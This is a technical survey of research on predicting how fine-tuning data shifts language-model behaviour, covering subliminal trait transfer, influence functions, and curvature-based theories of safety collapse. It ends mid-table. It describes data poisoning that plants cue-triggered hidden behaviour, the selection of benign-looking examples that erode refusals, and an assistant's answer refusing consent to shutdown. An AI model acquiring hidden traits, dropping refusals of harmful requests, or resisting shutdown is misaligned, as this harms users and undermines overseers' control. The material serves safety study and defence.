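A square is never negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to the teacher's movement. If the teacher reached its new weights by a gradient step on some loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged to first order. Averaged over the inputs, the right-hand side is ηΔ_TᵀKΔ_T, where K is now built from the inputs the student trains on. It is zero only if the teacher's change in weights has no first-order effect on its outputs for those inputs.

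The square arises because the same gradient appears twice, once in the teacher's change of output and once in the student's step. A student with different starting weights has a different gradient for the same input, so the two factors are unrelated and their product can have either sign.

The clearest demonstration uses a small network that recognises handwritten digits and has three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher is trained on the digits. The student starts from the same random weights and is trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports that, over 100 repetitions, students recognised an average of 55% of real digits, compared with 10% by guessing. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives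 the tangent kernel for this network. The number of extra outputs limits the rank of the link between what the student is trained on and what it learns as a result, so a network with very few extra outputs transfers less.

### From one step to a whole run

According to *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026), the theorem holds only near the shared start, and later steps need not stay aligned with the teacher's movement. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the alignment throughout training. The cosine between the gradients of the imitation loss and the digit loss averaged only 0.0075 and was positive on 78% of steps. Their network has about 270,000 weights, so two random directions would typically have a cosine of around 0.002, positive or negative.

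This tiny alignment was responsible for nearly all of the transfer. Whenever it was positive, Kitkana and Arora removed the part of the student's gradient that pointed along the digit gradient. Accuracy on digits fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. A milder remedy used a KL penalty to keep the student's extra outputs close to their starting values early in training, and it reduced accuracy only to 49%. Removing the aligned part requires the gradient of the unwanted trait, so it works only for a trait that someone has thought to look for.

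The number experiments are further from the theorem, because a system prompt does not change the teacher's weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) connects the two by showing that adding one fixed vector to the model's activations largely reproduces the system prompt's effect. Adding a fixed vector resembles a weight change, since a layer's bias weights do the same whatever the input. After training on the numbers, the student's activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the trait.

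Blank and colleagues could also predict which traits would transfer. For each of 16 animals, they added the vector to the untrained model and checked whether the model began to favour that animal. In Qwen, the result correlated at 0.75 with what students later learned, and the four animals for which the vector had no effect did not transfer. However, this prediction requires knowing the teacher's system prompt, which someone vetting a downloaded dataset will not know.

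### What a reader of the data misses

A person checking the number lists sees only numbers, but the gradient also depends on the model's weights. If a preference for owls makes certain numbers slightly more likely in a particular model, training that model on those numbers pushes its weights towards whatever made them more likely, including the preference for owls. The data doesn't need to contain any clue that is meaningful outside that model.

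In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) tested whether the link between animals and numbers runs through meaning, as it would if cats' nine lives led a cat-loving model to write more nines. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If the link ran through meaning, the noise should have blurred it and weakened the transfer. Instead, the change in preference was 1.9 times larger than without noise in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times larger in Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that much of the signal travels through accidental connections in the weights, which teacher and student share.

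Gradients can pick up some of this signal before training. When the teacher's trait came from an added vector instead of a system prompt, Hadley and Gultepe found that the average gradient on the teacher's numbers correlated with that vector. The untrained model's activations on the same numbers did not correlate with it. Blank and colleagues found a similar weak component for a system-prompted teacher by comparing its numbers with ordinary ones.

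The frequency of each number may also carry part of the signal, at least in small models. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced every number in the training lists with a random draw that matched only how often the teacher used each number. The altered lists kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in models with 160 million weights, and 5% to 36% in larger OLMo models with about a billion weights. In earlier studies of larger chat models, shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. Even where frequencies carry the signal, a reader could tell from them only that the teacher differs from the base model, not that the difference concerns owls.

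### Teachers and students from different models

In the original experiments, the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Many researchers took this to mean that teacher and student must share their starting weights. Tang and colleagues have since found transfer between different models, though it is usually much weaker. They trained thousands of students on number lists and counted those that were more likely to name the target animal than any control student was.

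| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

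The medians leave out the students that did not beat the controls, so they overstate the typical effect. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often came from long training that damaged the students' general language ability. Still, the results are consistent with the one-step theorem, which shows that a shared start is sufficient for alignment but not that it is necessary. A model trained on the outputs of another company's model is less likely to pick up hidden traits, but it still can.

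### When constraining the update makes things worse

Early replications gave conflicting results about when subliminal learning happens. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at an intermediate LoRA rank and vanished when they trained all the weights. Blank and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam.

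Neither conclusion has held up. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak appeared because Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. Training all the weights also transferred the preference with 500,000 different number lists. Plain gradient descent transferred it with 100,000 lists but not with 10,000 repeated many times. Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, likewise got transfer with full fine-tuning and with plain gradient descent when they steered the teacher by adding a vector.

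Nief and colleagues also found that a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under that prompt, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. The untrained model's rate was 8.9%, so testing the student without the system prompt would have missed most of the effect.

In the experiments by Feng and colleagues, more distinct examples strengthened the transfer at every rank. The overlap theorem's guarantee weakens as examples are added, but it is only a lower bound, so the actual effect can still be strong.

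Penalties on the weights strengthened the transfer too. With 10,000 examples, a rank-256 student barely acquired the preference for cats. After Feng and colleagues added a penalty that shrank its LoRA weights, it acquired the preference about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 student, or more strongly. They suggest that a constrained model can't memorise the lists one by one, so it has to find a simple change that accounts for all of them, such as "love cats". They have not yet tested this directly, and it may not apply to every behaviour. In earlier work they cite, a KL penalty towards the original model kept misalignment confined to the training topic.

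## Scoring training examples by their influence on a behaviour

A developer who expects fine-tuning to cause an unwanted change will want to know which training examples to remove. The forecasts described so far use the average gradient of a whole dataset, which doesn't separate the effects of individual examples. Influence functions score each example by its influence on the behaviour. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

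### What if one example counted slightly more?

Suppose a model has finished training on N examples, and its weights minimise the average loss. Now give one example, z, a little extra weight ε:

θ(ε) = the weights that minimise (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

The influence of z on a behaviour score f is the rate at which f changes as ε rises from zero. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise defines data attribution in general as measuring how much a chosen behaviour changes when a training example gets more or less weight. The derivation below follows *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023).

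1. At a minimum, the gradient is zero. The extra term adds ε∇L(z) to it, so the weights must move until something cancels that addition.
2. If the weights move by a small Δθ, the gradient of the original average changes by HΔθ. H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, which describes its curvature. The two changes cancel when HΔθ = −ε∇L(z), so Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
3. This move changes the score by ∇f·Δθ. Dividing by ε gives

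influence of z on f = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Adding a second copy of z corresponds to ε = 1/N, and deleting z to ε = −1/N.

The example gradient, ∇L(z), gives the direction in which z pushes the weights. The inverse curvature, H⁻¹, determines how far they move, given the rest of the data. The weights hardly move in steep directions, where even a small move would raise the loss on other examples, but they can move a long way in flat ones. The behaviour gradient, ∇f, converts the move into a change in behaviour. Without H⁻¹, the formula is the first-order forecast for a single gradient step on z.

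Accounting for curvature can change an example's estimated effect from zero to nonzero. Suppose a model has two weights, an example z has gradient (2, 2), and the behaviour has gradient (1, −1). The dot product is zero, so a plain gradient step on z would not change the behaviour. But if the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 1 along the second, H⁻¹∇L(z) is (0.2, 2) and the influence is −(0.2 − 2) = 1.8. In a dataset of 1,000 examples, a second copy of z would raise the behaviour score by about 0.0018.

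The derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of weights. Fine-tuning usually stops before that, and a large model has many sets of weights that fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse. Grosse and colleagues replace H with G + λI. G approximates the curvature and has no negative eigenvalues, and for language models it equals the Fisher information. The damping term λI keeps the inverse from becoming very large in directions where the curvature is close to zero.

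With this replacement, the formula estimates what would happen if someone trained the finished model a little more on z, while a penalty held its weights and its other outputs near their current values. That can differ from what would have happened if z had been missing from the start. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against the first of these outcomes, and they expect the method to miss large reorganisations that happen during training.

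### Making the calculation affordable

A model with 7 billion weights has a curvature matrix with 49 billion billion entries, which no computer can store. K-FAC, a method from 2015, approximates the curvature of each layer separately using two small matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this reduces 281 trillion entries to 34 million. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one again, which makes the approximation more accurate.

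Multiplying the behaviour gradient by the inverse curvature first also saves work, because the product is the same for every example and the program can compute it once. It then computes one gradient and one dot product per example.

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to scale influence functions from models with 300 million weights to language models with up to 52 billion. They searched for the pretraining texts that most influenced particular answers, such as one in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential texts only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". In the largest model, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which a ship's computer pleads with the crew to stay. They searched only part of the pretraining data and did not study fine-tuning.

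Gradient similarity is cheaper still, because it leaves out the curvature. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up first-order forecasts at several checkpoints saved during training:

score of z for test example z′ = Σ ηₜ ∇L(z; θₜ)·∇L(z′; θₜ)

Each term estimates how much a step on z at checkpoint t would lower the loss on z′. LESS adapts this method to choose fine-tuning data. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) explains that LESS uses cosines instead of dot products because an answer's length affects the size of its gradient and would otherwise dominate its score. LESS then keeps the top 5% of the candidate examples.

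Storing a gradient with billions of entries for every example is impractical, so most methods compress the gradients with a random projection, which multiplies each one by the same random matrix. This roughly preserves the angles between them. The typical error in a cosine is one over the square root of the number of values kept, or about 0.06 for 256 values. Nadaf found a cosine of only 0.02 between a first training step and the margin gradient, a third of that error, so heavy compression can hide a weak signal.

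Another option is to compute the scores on a smaller proxy model. Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, build the proxy by compressing the target model. In a small test network, ordinary compression distorted the influence ranking well before it raised the loss much. They therefore preserve the directions that matter most to the gradients, then train the proxy to match the target's gradients.

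For Llama-3.2-3B, scoring a dataset on one GPU took about 90 minutes with the full model and 43 to 51 minutes with a proxy, including the time to build the proxy. Models trained on data selected by the proxies averaged 47.5 to 49.0 points on three benchmarks, compared with 49.1 for data selected by the full model and 47.4 for data selected by the standard 1B model. These benchmarks measure intended skills, so the results don't show whether a proxy would also find the examples that cause an unintended change.

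### Which bad advice causes the most misalignment

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, tested influence scores on emergent misalignment by retraining models. They used three datasets of wrong advice about cars, careers and education from OpenAI's work on persona features. For each dataset, they fine-tuned the open model OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples with rank-32 LoRA. They asked the model 44 questions ten times each. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 9 for alignment, and answers below 3 counted as misaligned.

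To get the behaviour gradient, they sampled answers from the fine-tuned model and weighted the gradient of each answer's log-probability by the answer's alignment score minus the average score for that question. Good and bad answers to the same question then get weights with opposite signs, which cancels features they share, such as being in English or giving advice. They computed influence with both EK-FAC and gradient cosines, and EK-FAC did slightly better.

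They then removed a fifth of the examples and fine-tuned the original model again, repeating each test with 12 combinations of random starting values and data order. For career advice, the results were:

| Fifth removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random examples | about 45% |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
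| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard is a classifier that rates the harmfulness of requests and replies. It labelled all the bad advice unsafe, so Paulo and colleagues ranked the examples by its confidence. Influence scores separated the examples better than WildGuard's confidence did. Repeating some of the remaining examples to restore the original number of training steps made almost no difference, so the changes did not come from shorter training.

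The comparison was closer when half the advice was good. WildGuard distinguished good advice from bad almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. But removing examples by their EK-FAC scores changed misalignment slightly more than removing them by WildGuard's, so an example's harmfulness is evidently not the same as its effect on training.

In a second test, Paulo and colleagues checked whether the scores predict the effect of examples in the middle of the ranking. They sorted the data into ten equal bins by influence and trained a separate model on each. Misalignment generally rose with influence across the range, though not at every step. The model trained on the bottom bin had a misalignment rate about 20 points below that of a model trained on a random tenth of the data, and the model trained on the top bin had a rate about 20 points above it.

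Models trained only on the bottom fifth of examples by influence still became misaligned. They also learned the narrow task less well, giving bad advice in just under 80% of cases instead of about 95%, so some of the difference in broad misalignment may come from how strongly an example teaches the narrow task.

The most influential career advice was often absurd. One reply told a user to explain a career break by claiming to have worked undercover for an intelligence agency. A suggestion that an engineer with 14 years' experience take a beginners' course was among the least influential. Confident and plainly wrong replies tended to have higher influence scores, but these scores were more useful for selecting data than a language model's grades for such qualities.

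Scores from one model worked less well for another. For car advice, the rank correlation between the scores of most pairs of models was 0.3 to 0.6. For career and education advice, some correlations were negative. Correlations between repeated runs of the same model were 0.75 to 0.85. When Paulo and colleagues filtered OLMo's training data with other models' scores, the difference between the effects of removing the top-scoring and bottom-scoring fifths was usually smaller than with OLMo's own scores. Within the Qwen families, how well scores transferred had no simple relation to model size, so a smaller model from the same family may be a poor proxy.

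### What would turn the scores into a forecast

These scores are attributions rather than predictions, because the misaligned model had to be trained before they could be computed. Both the behaviour gradient and the gradients of the training examples came from that model. Computing the scores with only half of the test questions gave similar results, so the method did not simply fit the test.

A true forecast would compute every gradient, and the curvature, at the starting weights. It would also need examples of misaligned answers that someone could write by hand or take from an older misaligned model, because the original OLMo model gave aligned answers more than 95% of the time. Finally, it would have to predict how often the fine-tuned model will misbehave. A ranking of training examples can't do that, because even a harmless dataset has a top-ranked fifth.

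An earlier study comes closer. He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, searched the Alpaca and Dolly datasets for harmless-looking examples that weaken refusal. They took all gradients at the starting weights of Llama-2-7B-Chat. An example scored highly if its gradient resembled the average gradient of harmful replies more than that of safe replies to the same requests. They then fine-tuned the model on 100 examples at a time and measured how often it complied with harmful requests:

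| Training examples | Alpaca | Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 with the highest scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 with the lowest scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |

The original model complied with none of the requests, and a model trained on 100 openly harmful examples complied with 65.8%. Many of the selected examples were lists or maths problems, which a content filter would be unlikely to remove. Training on the selected examples also made the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat less likely to refuse. However, the lowest-scoring Dolly examples weakened refusal more than random ones did, and results on Dolly varied widely between runs.

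The comparison with safe replies was essential. When He and colleagues scored examples only by their similarity to harmful replies, the lowest-scoring Dolly examples produced 47.9% compliance and the highest-scoring ones 4.9%. This fits Nadaf's finding that most training data moves a behaviour score in much the same way, so the useful signal lies in a small difference. Subtracting the gradient for safe replies gives the gradient of a behaviour score that compares compliance with refusal.

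The experiment shows that gradients available before training can rank examples by the damage they will do. It is a weaker test of forecasting, because He and colleagues adjusted the score as they learned which versions worked. The score also did not estimate the compliance rate, which they learned only by training the model.

### Tracing a bad persona to web documents

If fine-tuning strengthens a persona that the model already has, the persona must come from pretraining. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for the persona's sources in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into separate features, on four open models. Some of these features became stronger in misaligned models and caused misalignment when the researchers strengthened them.

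They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated these features. This method uses no gradients. The top documents included stories about villains, accounts of domination and sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning a model on a feature's top 1,000 documents strengthened that feature in 21 of 23 cases.

Training on the documents did not make any of the three models coherently misaligned. Vetter and colleagues had turned the documents into pairs of prompts and replies, keeping the human author's content and tone. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that also gave incoherent answers 32% of the time. But when Gemma 3 27B was trained on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote based on the same documents, its misalignment rate reached 10.4%, with 9.6% of answers incoherent. With the same learning rate, training on questions and answers based on random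 documents gave a misalignment rate of 4.0%.

The subject of the documents mattered only when their form was suitable. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the question-and-answer format or the model-written style made the difference. They also do not know whether the four models' pretraining data included these documents, because the developers have not published it. Training strengthened the feature without producing the behaviour, so a score for the feature would have wrongly predicted that the behaviour would appear.

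### When the scores fail

Influence functions have done worse in other tests on large language models. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 20 harmful examples mixed with different numbers of harmless ones. For each harmful answer the model then gave, they checked whether the training example with the highest influence score was harmful.

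When half the data was harmful, three gradient-based methods were right 92.5% to 95% of the time. When only 8% was harmful, they were right 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, which is worse than guessing. A simple comparison of the model's activations was right 97.7% of the time. Results on Mistral-7B were less extreme, but comparing activations still worked far better.

Recognising harmful text differs from measuring influence, as WildGuard's results on mixed advice show. In this experiment, though, the harmful examples clearly made the model more compliant with harmful requests. Llama complied with 0.5% of them after training on harmless examples alone and with 90.5% after training on the mixture, so the scores should have identified the harmful examples. Li and colleagues attribute the failure to errors in approximating the inverse curvature, fine-tuning that stops before reaching a minimum, and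 the weak link between changes in weights and changes in behaviour. They did not test EK-FAC.

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used EK-FAC and tested its predictions by retraining models. Their target behaviour was declining to answer questions that have no known answer or rest on a false premise. For four models with 1 to 7 billion weights, they selected the 2.5% of training examples predicted to strengthen this behaviour most, and the 2.5% predicted to weaken it most. They then deleted each group or doubled its weight.

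The behaviour did not reliably change as the influence scores predicted, even though these scores are meant to predict the effect of giving training examples extra weight. The effects were unstable during training and sometimes opposite to the prediction, and varying the extra weight did not produce a consistent pattern.

Rewriting the replies in the selected examples worked much better than deleting the examples. When Luo and colleagues kept the prompts but substituted replies that declined to answer, the models declined more often. Replies that encouraged answering had the opposite effect. Both effects were larger than those from rewriting randomly chosen examples, and the same contrast appeared for refusals of unsafe requests. Using the scores therefore helped select examples that could change the behaviour when rewritten, even though the scores could not predict the effect of deleting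 them.

Paulo and colleagues may have had an easier task because their datasets contained only bad advice and they removed a fifth of the data at once. Luo and colleagues changed a small part of a general dataset, so other examples may have made up for those they removed.

### Influences do not simply add up

To score a group of examples, researchers usually add the scores of its members. This relies on the linear approximation, and the effects of examples in actual training need not add up. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two near-duplicates. Each looks influential on its own, but adding both examples has about the same effect as adding one.

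Suppose a model has one weight, θ = 0, and the loss of interest is ½(1 − θ)², which starts at 0.5. Two near-duplicate examples would each raise θ by 0.5. The slope of the loss at θ = 0 is −1, so each example has a predicted effect of −0.5. Together, the predicted effects add up to a drop of 1, which is impossible because it would make the loss negative. The first example actually lowers the loss by 0.375 and the second by only 0.125.

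Heo and colleagues correct for this by including the curvature of the target. If a group moves the weights by δ, the predicted change is

∇f·δ + ½ δᵀH_f δ

where H_f is the matrix of second derivatives of f. The first term is the usual sum. The second has a part for every pair of examples and shows whether they repeat each other's effect. Here it equals ½ × 1² = 0.5, which corrects the predicted fall from 1 to the true value of 0.5.

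The error from summing individual influence scores depends on the model and the group. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) tested logistic regression models by removing groups of up to a quarter of the training data. The summed scores often got the size of the effect wrong but ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) proves that a group's average effect equals the sum of the individual influences plus a remainder, so the sum is accurate only when the remainder is small.

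Heo and colleagues chose groups of similar examples and compared their summed influence scores with the results of retraining. Across six small models, the correlation between the two ranged from strong to near zero. Their correction raised the correlation in every case, by as much as 0.67.

They also used the scores to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, separately for each of seven tasks:

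| Selection method | Average test score |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.0 |
| Highest individual influence | 57.3 |
| LESS | 61.2 |
| Influence with the pair correction | 66.9 |

Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores was worse than choosing at random, with 19% correct answers on grade-school maths against 47%. In smaller experiments on images, the top-scoring examples came from only a few classes, which suggests that redundancy was a large part of the problem.

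The results on bad advice are also hard to reconcile with the idea that the effects of training examples simply add up. Paulo and colleagues found that a random 5% of the examples could produce slightly more misalignment than the full dataset. If the effects were additive, the full dataset should have produced the most.

Some researchers instead fit a formula, called a datamodel, to the results of many training runs on different subsets of the data. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) reports that, for fine-tuning on factual associations, a datamodel that included interactions between examples predicted results better than one that only added their effects. This approach needs far more training than a gradient forecast.

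Interactions between training examples can also strengthen their effects. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned examples with little or no effect alone could give a model a hidden behaviour when similar clean examples were added. The behaviour appeared mainly when a prompt contained a particular cue. They observed this for several behaviours, including misalignment, in experiments on two small language models and an image classifier.

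One possible explanation comes from a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the cue and the task always occur together, so training could link the unwanted behaviour to either one. It tends to link the behaviour to the task, because that needs a smaller change in the weights. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without the cue or the behaviour, links the behaviour to the cue instead. The regression does not explain every result, because enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without clean data.

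The pair correction would not solve this problem, because it still assumes that each example moves the weights by the same amount whatever else is in the dataset. Here the clean examples change what the model learns from the poisoned ones. A developer who scores a batch of data separately and then mixes it with other data could miss this effect entirely, so a forecast has to use the full mixture the model will train on.

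## Curvature: how much an update will disturb a behaviour

In an influence function, the curvature of the training loss determines how far one example can move the weights. A behaviour also has its own curvature, which determines how much it changes when the weights move. The behaviour's curvature matters most when the model has already learned the behaviour well, because a first-order forecast then predicts almost no damage.

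### Why the first-order change vanishes

Take a model that refuses 90% of the requests in some borderline category, and suppose this is exactly the rate its developers want. Suppose also that raising one weight by a small amount δ raises the log-odds of refusing by δ. The log-probability of a refusal then rises by about 0.1δ, and that of a compliant answer falls by about 0.9δ. Averaged over the model's own replies, these changes cancel:

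0.9 × 0.1δ − 0.1 × 0.9δ = 0

The first-order changes in log-probability average to zero because the probabilities sum to one. The average of their squares is (0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9²)δ², or 0.09δ², and 0.09 is the Fisher information for this weight. Half this average approximates the KL divergence between the old and new models. If δ is 0.2, the approximation gives 0.0018, and the true divergence is 0.0017.

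With many weights, the Fisher information is a matrix:

F = average of s sᵀ, where s = ∇ log p(reply | prompt; θ)

KL divergence ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ

The average is over prompts that test the behaviour and over replies sampled from the starting model. ΔθᵀFΔθ is the mean square of s·Δθ, the first-order change in a reply's log-probability.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, use this quadratic term to build a theory of how fine-tuning reduces safety. They score a behaviour by the average log-probability of ideal replies, and assume that the starting model gives every reply its ideal probability. The score is then at its maximum, so its slope is zero and any fall equals the KL divergence. A real model falls short of the ideal and has some slope, so they also give a weaker assumption that is enough for their theorems. It requires the score to fall by at least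 the quadratic term, minus an error that shrinks with the cube of the step size.

Other scores for the same behaviour can still have a nonzero gradient. In the example, the refusal rate changes by about 0.09δ, and a margin between two fixed answers, such as Nadaf's, can have a large gradient. Like the KL divergence, the quadratic term does not indicate the direction of the change, so it has the same value for Δθ and −Δθ.

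### Equal steps, unequal costs

Suppose a model has two weights and F is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 1. The disturbance from a step (a, b) is ½(100a² + b²).

| Step | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| (0.02, 0) | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| (0, 0.02) | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| (0, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.02 |

Changing the first weight disturbs the behaviour a hundred times as much as changing the second by the same amount, and the second weight can move ten times as far as the first for the same disturbance. A penalty on the length of the update would be the same for both of the equal steps.

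In a real model, the sensitive directions are usually mixtures of many weights. They are the eigenvectors of F with the largest eigenvalues, and the largest eigenvalue of all is called the sharpness. A step of length α along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ disturbs the behaviour by ½λα².

Springer and colleagues argue that a few directions account for most of a safety behaviour's sensitivity. To check this, they computed gradients for 100 safe replies, compressed the gradient for each weight matrix to 4,096 numbers, and built F from the results. The eigenvalues fell off sharply. A matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues, so some of this drop is automatic, and only the steepness of the fall within those 100 supports the claim. Guo and colleagues also found a few dominant directions, but in their measurements safety training made the curvature flatter.

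### Why a random update would do little harm

If only a few directions matter, an update seems likely to miss them. A random step in a space of n dimensions has, on average, 1/n of its squared length along any one direction. Springer and colleagues show that a random step of length η therefore has an average cost of

η² × (sum of the eigenvalues of F) / 2n

If a model has a billion weights and is sensitive in only 100 directions, each with eigenvalue 100, a step of length 0.02 along one of those directions disturbs the behaviour by 0.02. A random step of the same length disturbs it by about 0.000000002 on average, ten million times less.

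Fine-tuning on an unrelated task can damage refusal because updates follow gradients, and the gradients of unrelated prompts have directions in common. Random updates would almost never do this damage. In Nadaf's test, the cosine between a first step on harmless chat and the gradient of the misalignment margin was about 2,000 times the typical cosine for a random step. The disturbance grows with the square of the cosine, so along that one direction the real step would disturb the behaviour about four million times as much as a random step of the same length.

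The damage also looks far from random. Springer and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing a particular 3% of the weights destroyed a model's safety training, while removing a random 3% had little effect. They also note that He and colleagues found especially damaging examples in a harmless dataset by comparing gradients.

### How the path can bend

If the first gradient has a component along a sensitive direction, the damage starts at once. The weights move along that direction in proportion to the training time t (the number of steps times the learning rate). The damage grows with the square of that movement, so doubling the training time quadruples it.

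A developer might try to avoid this by choosing data whose gradient is perpendicular to every sensitive direction. Springer and colleagues argue that such protection may not last, because the gradient changes as the weights move. A small example shows how this can happen. Let the weights be a and b, both starting at zero, and let the fine-tuning loss be

L = ab − b

The gradient is (b, a − 1), which is (0, −1) at the start, so gradient descent begins by raising b without changing a. Once b is positive, the gradient's first entry is also positive, and a starts to fall. After a short time t, b is about t and a is about −t²/2.

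In general, a path that follows the gradient in very small steps satisfies

Δθ ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg

where g is the first gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. The term −tg is the straight path that a first-order forecast assumes, and ½t²Hg is the bend. Here Hg is (−1, 0), so the path bends along a, although the first gradient has no component there.

If the protected behaviour is sensitive only to a, with F = diag(100, 0), its cost grows with the fourth power of the training time. If it is also slightly sensitive to b, the growth is slower:

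| Training time | b | a | Cost, F = diag(100, 0) | Cost, F = diag(100, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.00625 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.32 | 0.40 |

### The instability condition and the quartic law

Springer and colleagues define an "Alignment Instability Condition" with three parts:

1. **Low-rank sensitivity.** A few eigenvalues of F are large, and all the others add up to almost nothing.
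2. **Initial orthogonality.** The first fine-tuning gradient has almost no component along the sensitive directions.
3. **Curvature coupling.** The bend, Hg, does have a component along them. Its size, weighted by the square roots of the eigenvalues, is at least γ.

When all three hold, the movement along the sensitive directions, weighted in the same way, is at least about γt²/2. Half the square of this is the cost:

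cost ≥ about γ²t⁴/8

In the example, γ is √100 × 1 = 10, so the bound is 12.5t⁴, which matches the table's fourth column. Doubling the training time multiplies the bound by 16.

A quantity that grows this way is small at first and then rises steeply. Springer and colleagues suggest this is why safety can seem to fail suddenly during fine-tuning. This growth pattern also implies that checking only the first gradient is not enough. Removing the sensitive component from every gradient would stop movement along the original sensitive directions, but the sensitive directions can rotate as the weights change, so a developer would have to keep recomputing them.

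### Does the damage really grow this way?

The derivation describes plain gradient descent in very small steps, but most fine-tuning uses Adam. It also covers only the start of training, while a quadratic description of the path is still accurate. Even then, the disturbance should grow with t⁴ only within a limited window. A small initial overlap of size ε causes movement of about εt, which is larger than the bend at very short times, so the disturbance first grows with t². In the example, if the first gradient had a component of 0.01 along a, the bend would overtake this movement only at t = 0.02.

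Weak sensitivity in other directions can also hide the fourth-power growth. With F = diag(100, 1), doubling the time from 0.1 to 0.2 multiplies the disturbance by 6.4, not 16. The disturbance is still larger than with diag(100, 0), so this is consistent with a lower bound, but a measured exponent would be below four.

The proof also has a gap, because its quadratic estimate of the disturbance could be off by as much as a multiple of t³. For small t, t³ is larger than t⁴ (ten times larger at t = 0.1), so subtracting the error can cancel the bound. The error may be smaller in particular cases, but the proof does not establish this. If the sensitive directions rotate, the bend must also outweigh the effect of the rotation.

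Springer and colleagues did not measure how the damage grew with training time, so their experiments do not test the exponent. They also did not measure γ, which they consider too computationally demanding. They may be overestimating the computation needed, because estimating Hg takes only two gradients, one at the starting weights and one a short step away. Their description of the damage as inevitable applies only when fine-tuning meets the third part of the condition, and whether ordinary fine-tuning does so is unknown until someone measures γ.

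Any period of accelerating damage may be short, because in Nadaf's runs nearly all of the rise in the misalignment margin had happened by the first measurement, at step 20 of 375. But the margin is a different measure from the quadratic term, and the damage could still have accelerated briefly before step 20.

### An overlap score for finished updates

The experiments tested the simpler claim that the quadratic cost distinguishes damaging updates from harmless ones. Springer and colleagues took the weight change ΔW for each matrix, compressed it with the same random projection they had used for F, and computed

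overlap score = uᵀFu, where u is the compressed ΔW

Apart from the compression, this is twice the quadratic cost. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets, once by training all the weights and once with rank-64 LoRA. Each model then answered 520 harmful requests, and a judge model scored the harmfulness of its answers from 1 to 5.

| Dataset | Qwen, all weights | Llama, all weights | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, LoRA |
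|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.24 | 1.11 |
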